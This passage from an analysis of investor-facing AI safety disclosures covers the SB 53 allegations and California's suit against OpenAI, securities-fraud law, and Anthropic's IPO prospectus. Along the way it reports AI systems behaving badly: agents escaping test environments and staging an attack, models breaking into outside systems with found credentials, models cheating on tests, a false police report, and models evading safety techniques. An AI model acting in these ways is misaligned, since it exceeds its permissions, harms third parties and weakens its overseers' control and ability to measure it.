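That is a fair answer for cyber offence. OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, so readers had little reason to think the model was harmless. The answer is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk. An investor would have found no tier in the September card for the risk that had become most prominent after the Hugging Face attack.

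OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. It could then argue that it had followed its framework, but it would still have to explain why its model reports omitted the summary of results that SB 53 requires for catastrophic risks.

The maximum fine would be $3 million if California treated each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted all four risks separately for each release. The allegation is more useful to investors than either figure because it shows that outsiders can check a specific promise using only the published documents, and it gives investors a precise question to ask OpenAI's managers.

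Earlier, in February, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also disputed that accusation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, as announced in his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

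The front page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law lets officials act against conditions that endanger a community. A violation of SB 53 could still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because a practice can be "unlawful" under that law if it breaks another statute.

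Bonta had practical reasons to choose the older laws. They allow the state to seek an injunction, and they don't require the attack to meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The state's emergency office had said the attack did not meet that definition.

Part of the case concerns OpenAI's public assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading and that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. He also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment.

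The complaint also includes OpenAI's statement to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No disclosure under SB 53 had given investors this figure, which was not available to them on 13 November but was by 17 November. It is performance evidence from the company itself, but investors have no matching count for its rivals and can't calculate a rate without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran.

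Even the state may not have the full record. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with some public material, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If he struggled to get details with subpoena powers, a fund with a 1% stake is unlikely to get more by asking, though a fund that has not yet invested can still refuse to buy.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). His claim has some support. Four days earlier, nonprofits including Public Citizen had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies together. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also cites incidents involving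 Anthropic's models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. An investor shouldn't conclude from the state's choice of defendant that OpenAI is the least safe of the five.

The state's case is at an early stage. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta restated the state's main claims in a newsletter on 22 November, but coverage of the suit mentions no ruling on them. Investors should treat the claims as one side's account, except for any facts that OpenAI accepts.

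The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 would cost OpenAI up to $200,000. But courts can instead count misleading communications, as a California appeals court did in 2022 when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its pelvic mesh implants, under this law and a related one on advertising. This older consumer law could therefore cost a developer far more than SB 53.

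Other states can use their own consumer laws in the same way. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

### Could a misled investor sue for securities fraud?

None of these fines would compensate an investor who overpaid for shares. SB 53 lets only the Attorney General recover its penalties, so the investor would have to rely on another law. The main federal one is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which bans fraud in the purchase or sale of any security, including shares in private companies. Courts require a private plaintiff to prove a material misstatement or misleading omission, intent, a connection to a purchase or sale, reliance, and an economic loss caused by the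 misstatement or omission.

#### A material misstatement or misleading omission

A false test result is a misstatement of fact, but a broken promise counts as one only if the company never meant to keep it. Opinions are harder to classify. In *Omnicare* (2015), which concerned a different securities provision, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis. By that reasoning, a company might be liable if it rated its risk as "low" after its own experts had advised otherwise.

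The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misstatements, even if another law required the disclosure. An investor therefore couldn't sue under that part merely because OpenAI's risk tiers were missing, but might have a claim if OpenAI had also stated that it had published every assessment its framework called for.

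The statement must also be material. For an uncertain event, courts weigh both its probability and its size. If a false report made company B look as safe as company A, investors in B would unknowingly face an extra 10% yearly chance of losing 60% of their investment. A reasonable investor would probably want to know about that extra expected loss of 6% a year.

#### Intent

The investor must show "scienter", which means that the company intended to deceive or, in the federal appeals courts, that it was at least reckless. An honest mistake or ordinary carelessness is not enough.

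The investor's complaint must also include specific facts that make fraud at least as likely as any innocent explanation. Courts normally bar plaintiffs from demanding the company's documents until the case survives a motion to dismiss. The best evidence may be in a redacted passage or a confidential filing that the investor cannot see before then. A whistleblower or a state's complaint could supply the missing facts.

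#### A connection to a purchase or sale

Only people who bought or sold shares can sue under Rule 10b-5, so a shareholder who kept their stake because of a reassuring but misleading safety report has no claim.

A buyer must show that the statement was connected to the trade. A developer might reply that it wrote its framework for regulators and customers, but that argument would be weaker if it had shared the framework with prospective investors in its data room or discussed it in a sales presentation.

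#### Economic loss and its cause

The investor must have lost money and must show that the hidden facts caused the loss. Paying an inflated price for the shares isn't enough. If a fund buys shares when a company is worth $100 billion, and a concealed safety failure comes out a year later when the company is worth $150 billion, the fund could argue that the shares would otherwise have been worth even more. But without a daily share price, it would have trouble proving how much of the difference came from the failure.

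### Why private buyers must usually prove actual reliance

Reliance means that the false statement influenced the decision to buy. Buyers of listed shares often don't have to prove this individually. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let courts presume that the price of a share in an efficient market reflects all material public statements, including false ones. Under this presumption, someone who bought at the market price relied on the false statement indirectly, even if they never read it. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

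Shares in a private AI developer do not trade in an efficient market, so a court has no basis for presuming that a false statement in a system card affected their price. A buyer therefore normally has to prove that they knew of the statement and acted on it.

Two funds might buy the same shares on the same day at the same price. The first fund's investment memo quotes the company's claim that its safeguards passed an outside test, while the second fund never opened the safety documents. If the claim was false, both overpaid by the same amount, but only the first has good evidence that it relied on the claim. Investors who use safety documents should therefore save the version they read and record how it affected their decision before investing.

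Courts also presume reliance in cases that are mainly about omissions, under *Affiliated Ute* (1972). This presumption rarely helps investors when the company has published long documents about the subject. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply it to a pension fund that had bought Volkswagen bonds in a private offering before the carmaker's emissions cheating became public. The fund had alleged false statements as well as omissions, so its case was not mainly about omissions.

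The purchase agreement can create another obstacle, because sellers often ask buyers to state that they relied only on the promises in the contract. Courts differ on how far this blocks a federal fraud claim, but an experienced fund that signs such a clause will find reliance much harder to prove. A buyer can also ask the company to confirm in the contract that its published safety documents are accurate. If they are not, the buyer could sue for breach of contract without proving intent.

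The reliance rule also makes it harder for small shareholders to share the cost of a case. Courts are reluctant to certify a class action if each member must prove what they read. An employee or small fund with $200,000 of shares could easily spend more than that on lawyers by suing alone.

The SEC has an easier task than investors who sue because it doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on a statement. In 2018 it charged the private blood-testing company Theranos with misleading investors about what its technology could do. The SEC could bring a similar case over an AI safety claim, but it would still have to prove that the claim was false and material. Any money it recovered might go to investors.

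California also has its own securities laws. Under the California Legislature's *Corporations Code section 2207*, a corporation may owe a penalty of up to $1 million if, among other conditions, it knows that an officer made a false statement meant to inflate its share value. The penalty again does not compensate investors. Another part of the code gives some buyers a better route than Rule 10b-5. If a seller misstates a material fact in a sale within California, the buyer can sue without proving reliance, and the seller must show that it took reasonable care or that the buyer knew the truth. But the claim is against whoever sold the shares, so a fund could use it against a developer if it bought shares directly from the developer in a funding round, but generally not if it bought them from an employee.

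## What securities filings add and what investors use

A company that offers shares to the American public must register the offering with the SEC, usually on a form called an S-1, and give buyers a prospectus. Two frontier developers did this in 2026, giving buyers a prospectus that earlier investors in the same companies never had. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

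### What a prospectus is for

A prospectus has to cover what a reasonable investor would want to know before buying. It includes the company's audited annual accounts, its ownership and control, how it plans to use the money, and the material factors that make the shares risky. These disclosures are based on what matters to investors, whereas the state safety laws are based on danger to the public. A model that slightly raised the chance of a mass-casualty attack would matter under California's law even if it hardly changed the company's expected profits. The theft of a model could matter greatly to shareholders without triggering a report to the state.

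A prospectus presents even the most severe dangers as business risks. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that "could adversely affect our business".

SEC staff review a registration statement and can ask for changes. Anthropic submitted its draft confidentially on 1 June, 21 weeks before the public filing (Anthropic, 2026). But the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, so the review does not replace an outside evaluation of the models. The SEC normally publishes staff comment letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect. Anthropic's took effect on 18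 November, so the letters could appear from mid-December. Investors could then see whether the staff questioned any of the safety statements.

Private investors had none of this. US law lets companies sell shares to institutions and wealthy individuals without a prospectus, on the theory that such buyers can ask for what they need. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Some of those investors presumably saw confidential material, but anyone relying on public information had much less. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* tried to reconstruct the filing before it came out, using unaudited information from company announcements, investor materials that had reached the press, and a competitor's S-1 that disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract.

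### Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors

Anthropic's public filing of 26 October devoted 93 of its 335 pages, or 28%, to risk factors. SpaceX's devoted 38 of more than 250, or at most 15%, and those pages covered rockets and satellites as well as AI. Anthropic's section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

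The length of a risk-factor section is a poor guide to how safe a company's AI is. SpaceX's filing has fewer pages of risk factors than Anthropic's, but in Gray Swan's tests SpaceX's Grok model cheated in about half of all runs and Anthropic's in about 4%. A company can write a long section because it faces more risks, because it is more candid, or because its lawyers want to cover every possible complaint. The IPO specialist Jay Ritter told CBS News that long lists of risks are normal in these filings.

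The content is more useful. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It had already announced incidents of this kind in the summer, so the disclosure was not entirely new to investors, but Anthropic did not have to include it in any document that SB 53 makes public.

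Other passages concern how well Anthropic can judge its own safety:

- Its models perform a growing share of its research, including safety research, and misaligned behaviour "could undermine that work", as quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.
- Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline.
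- People have circumvented its safeguards before and may do so again, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).
- No single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic incident.

An investor could use the second of these to interpret Anthropic's next "low" risk rating, since the same rating will be weaker evidence in a year if the company expects its measurements to become less reliable. The insurance warning suggests that shareholders could bear losses that they would expect insurance to cover at another kind of company.

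#### Candid or evasive

Readers disagree about how frank the section is. Mills calls it "unusually candid". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic downplayed the danger "quite a lot", mentioned existential risk only briefly, and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Both can be right, because few companies have told investors that their product might threaten humanity, but Anthropic's leaders have described the risk more strongly elsewhere. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised" about catastrophic or existential risks.

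That wording is hard to use in a valuation, because "could" is accurate whether the chance of harm is one in a million or one in four. In the earlier example, an investor needed to know whether the yearly risk of a serious incident was 5% or 15%, and a list of things that could happen doesn't give that probability.

Every company has to calculate its accounting figures under the same standards, which gives them a common scale that risk factors and the safety documents lack. An investor can compare Anthropic's revenue with SpaceX's and know roughly what the comparison means.

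Most companies' filings are also much more upbeat about AI than Anthropic's. Strauss and co-authors studied more than 7,800 company filings on AI and found about two-thirds of them overwhelmingly positive. Frontier developers can make up only a tiny part of that sample, so the result mainly describes how companies generally present AI to investors. If an upbeat tone is the norm, an investor learns little from finding it in a developer's filing, and should pay more attention to specific admissions that a company would rather not make.

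#### A penalty for being open

Anthropic also told investors that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny of the company "compared to less transparent competitors", in a passage quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026). It added that the regulation it supports could raise its costs and slow its growth.

If officials and investors react only to what a company admits, its rivals have a reason to admit less. SB 53 only partly solves this problem, because Anthropic's most revealing material goes beyond what the act requires. Anthropic itself describes this incentive, and it has an interest in presenting itself as the open company that suffers for its honesty. Lansing argues that the company's public worry about safety is good publicity.

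### What each kind of document leaves out

The table compares what US securities rules and the state safety laws make available. "No specific duty" means a company must include the fact in its prospectus only if it is material to investors.

| What an investor might want to know | Prospectus | Documents under the state safety laws |
|---|---|---|
| How much money is at stake | Accounts in a standard format | Nothing |
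| Who elects the board | Share classes and voting rights | Internal governance, in the company's own words |
| Whether models broke into outside systems during tests | No specific duty, but Anthropic disclosed it | No public report, on California's reading of SB 53 |
| How a new model did in risk assessments | No specific duty | Summary in the model report |
| Which thresholds trigger safeguards | No specific duty | Safety framework |
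| What outside evaluators did | No specific duty | Extent of their involvement |
| Risks from unreleased models | No specific duty | Summary sent to the state only |

The financial figures help an investor estimate what a safety failure would cost. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A problem that took all its products off the market for a week would have cost, at that quarter's pace:

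$16,956 million ÷ 92 days × 7 days ≈ $1.29 billion

That is about 1,290 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Anthropic would also have to keep paying for computing power during a pause. It had about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, and some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. An investor reading a promise to hold back a dangerous model should therefore consider how much keeping that promise would cost the company.

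The prospectus also shows who could make that decision. Seven co-founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally chooses the majority of the directors. Buyers of ordinary shares therefore can't vote the management out over safety concerns. Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. SB 53's requirement to describe internal governance would not necessarily make a company disclose any of this.

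Anthropic's prospectus discusses some safety choices because they have lost the company business. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. The dispute falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so the company could leave it out of the documents that law requires.

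An investor who read only the prospectus would also miss safety information. SB 53 requires a report for every new model, but securities rules do not require a new prospectus each time. To learn which tests were run on Claude Mythos 5.2, or how its safeguards differed from Fable's, an investor would have to read the system card. California can also hold the company to its safety framework, whereas a risk factor describes what might go wrong, usually without promising to do anything about it.

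Unlike private companies, listed companies have to keep reporting after the offering. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2023, they must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The disclosure is public and names the company, unlike an incident report under SB 53. But the rule concerns a company's own systems and data. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had both been listed in July, Hugging Face might have had to report the attack, while OpenAI, whose models carried it out, might not have.

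### One threshold in five documents

Anthropic's changing account of how much AI has sped up its own research shows what the sale of shares added to its disclosures. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI-driven progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning that a year's progress would take two years at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

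| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position | Why it published the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk Report | Acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" | Voluntary policy |
| 26 October | First public S-1 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards | Share offering |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed one before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold | Share offering |
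| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but was uncertain | Model release |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Threshold met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress | Share offering |

A week before its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic had warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. In the amendment, it disclosed that this had already happened. Companies have a good legal reason to make such changes, because describing a past event as only a possibility can mislead buyers. The new wording gives investors performance evidence, since it shows that Anthropic's system for noticing faster progress had failed at least once.

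The system card of 9 November assesses one model, while the amendment of 10 November covers where Anthropic expects its research to go, so the two can differ without contradicting each other. An investor who read only the card, the document closest to what SB 53 requires, could easily have concluded that the company was still below the threshold.

Zinner, writing two days after the determination, found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the prospectus seems to have been the only place where the company had made it public. SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to announce that it had met the threshold, because the threshold belongs to a voluntary policy. Securities law gave the company a strong reason to disclose this, because it was about to sell shares and a buyer might have considered the omission misleading.

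IPO buyers could read the news in the amendment eight days before the shares were priced on 18 November. A private investor who bought in September had only the August report. If Anthropic had not been going public, that investor might have had to wait for the next risk report to learn the news.

The disclosure does much worse on verifiability. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its forecasts for those models are among the material it would not let METR publish. Zinner points out that outside evaluators could at least examine a speed-up already visible in the company's data, whereas this determination depends on forecasts. Relying on forecasts is still sensible for safety, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof would act late.

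#### What buyers might have made of it

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for recording critical development work and using AI to look for security threats from people and models inside the company, but it does not commit Anthropic to a pause. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of alignment. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its published safety roadmaps are goals that it will grade itself against, not firm commitments. An investor should therefore expect some extra cost, but not necessarily a delay in the next model.

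Many buyers may have welcomed the news about the threshold. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. On that reading, reaching the threshold is progress towards the plan as well as a rise in risk.

The price does not show which view prevailed. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week after the determination, gave a range of $70 to $78 a share for 825 million shares. The next day, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83, about 12% above the middle of the range. The determination did not deter enough buyers to stop the sale. But the price also reflected revenue growth, the new models and demand for a famous company's shares, and nobody can observe what it would have been without the disclosure.

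### Evidence that investors use the safety documents

There is very little public evidence that investors use the documents that the three regimes require. No venture fund, sovereign fund, pension fund, insurer or rating agency appears to have described a decision based on a safety framework, model report or other required document. There is therefore no record of whether such investors responded to the documents by asking for a lower price, refusing to buy or pressing for changes.

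The closest examples come from analysts of private companies, who looked to other sources. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private markets, gave Anthropic 8.0 for "governance optionality" before the S-1 filing and expected the filing to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5. It wanted to know whether the founders would have control through a special class of shares and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status. These questions bear on safety, but PitchBook expected the prospectus to answer them. Anthropic's SB 53 framework had by then been public for months. It was the first such plan from a major company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

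Augment's reconstruction supports the same conclusion. Augment set out to organise the public record as a prospectus would, and it singled out funding announcements, leaked investor materials and a rival's securities filing. This shows which sources Augment thought most useful for valuing the company, though it does not prove that Augment ignored the safety documents.

Investors have asked for information on AI in other settings. At Apple's 2024 annual meeting, more than a third of the votes, including those of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, supported a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI. The proposal came before any of the three regimes took effect and concerned the ethics of using AI, not catastrophic risk. The vote is evidence that large investors want disclosure, but not that they read what frontier developers now publish.

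It is easier to show that groups other than investors use AI companies' disclosures. Anthropic says regulators act on its disclosures, and watchdogs relied on published frameworks and model reports when they accused OpenAI of breaking its promises.

#### How much the silence means

Venture funds rarely publish their reasons for buying, so their silence about system cards is only weak evidence that they don't use them. The documents that the laws require are also new, and the most detailed ones are confidential.

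Rating agencies and public pension funds explain more of what they do. A rating agency normally publishes its reasons for a rating, so if safety frameworks had become important to its view of a developer's debt, it would probably say so. Insurers are somewhere in between. They have the strongest reason to study the documents, given Anthropic's warning about the size of a possible claim, but they usually keep their questions to customers private.

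Anthropic's listing creates new ways to find out. Its shares now have a daily price, so researchers could run the kind of event study that Hamilton ran on polluters. They would need either large effects or a great deal of patience. Suppose that Anthropic's abnormal return varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4%. By the usual statistical standard, a single disclosure would stand out only if it moved the price by about 1.96 × 4%, or 7.8%. If safety disclosures had an average effect as small as the 0.284% in Hamilton's study, the number of separate disclosures needed for that average to stand out would be about:

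(1.96 × 4 ÷ 0.284)² ≈ 762

At one disclosure a week, that would take more than 14 years.

Analysts' reports could answer this much sooner. Anthropic's offering had 22 underwriters, and analysts at underwriting banks usually wait about 25 days after trading begins to publish, so their first reports are due in mid-December. If the analysts cite the system cards or the California framework when they explain a price target, that would be the first clear evidence that professional investors' advisers use them.
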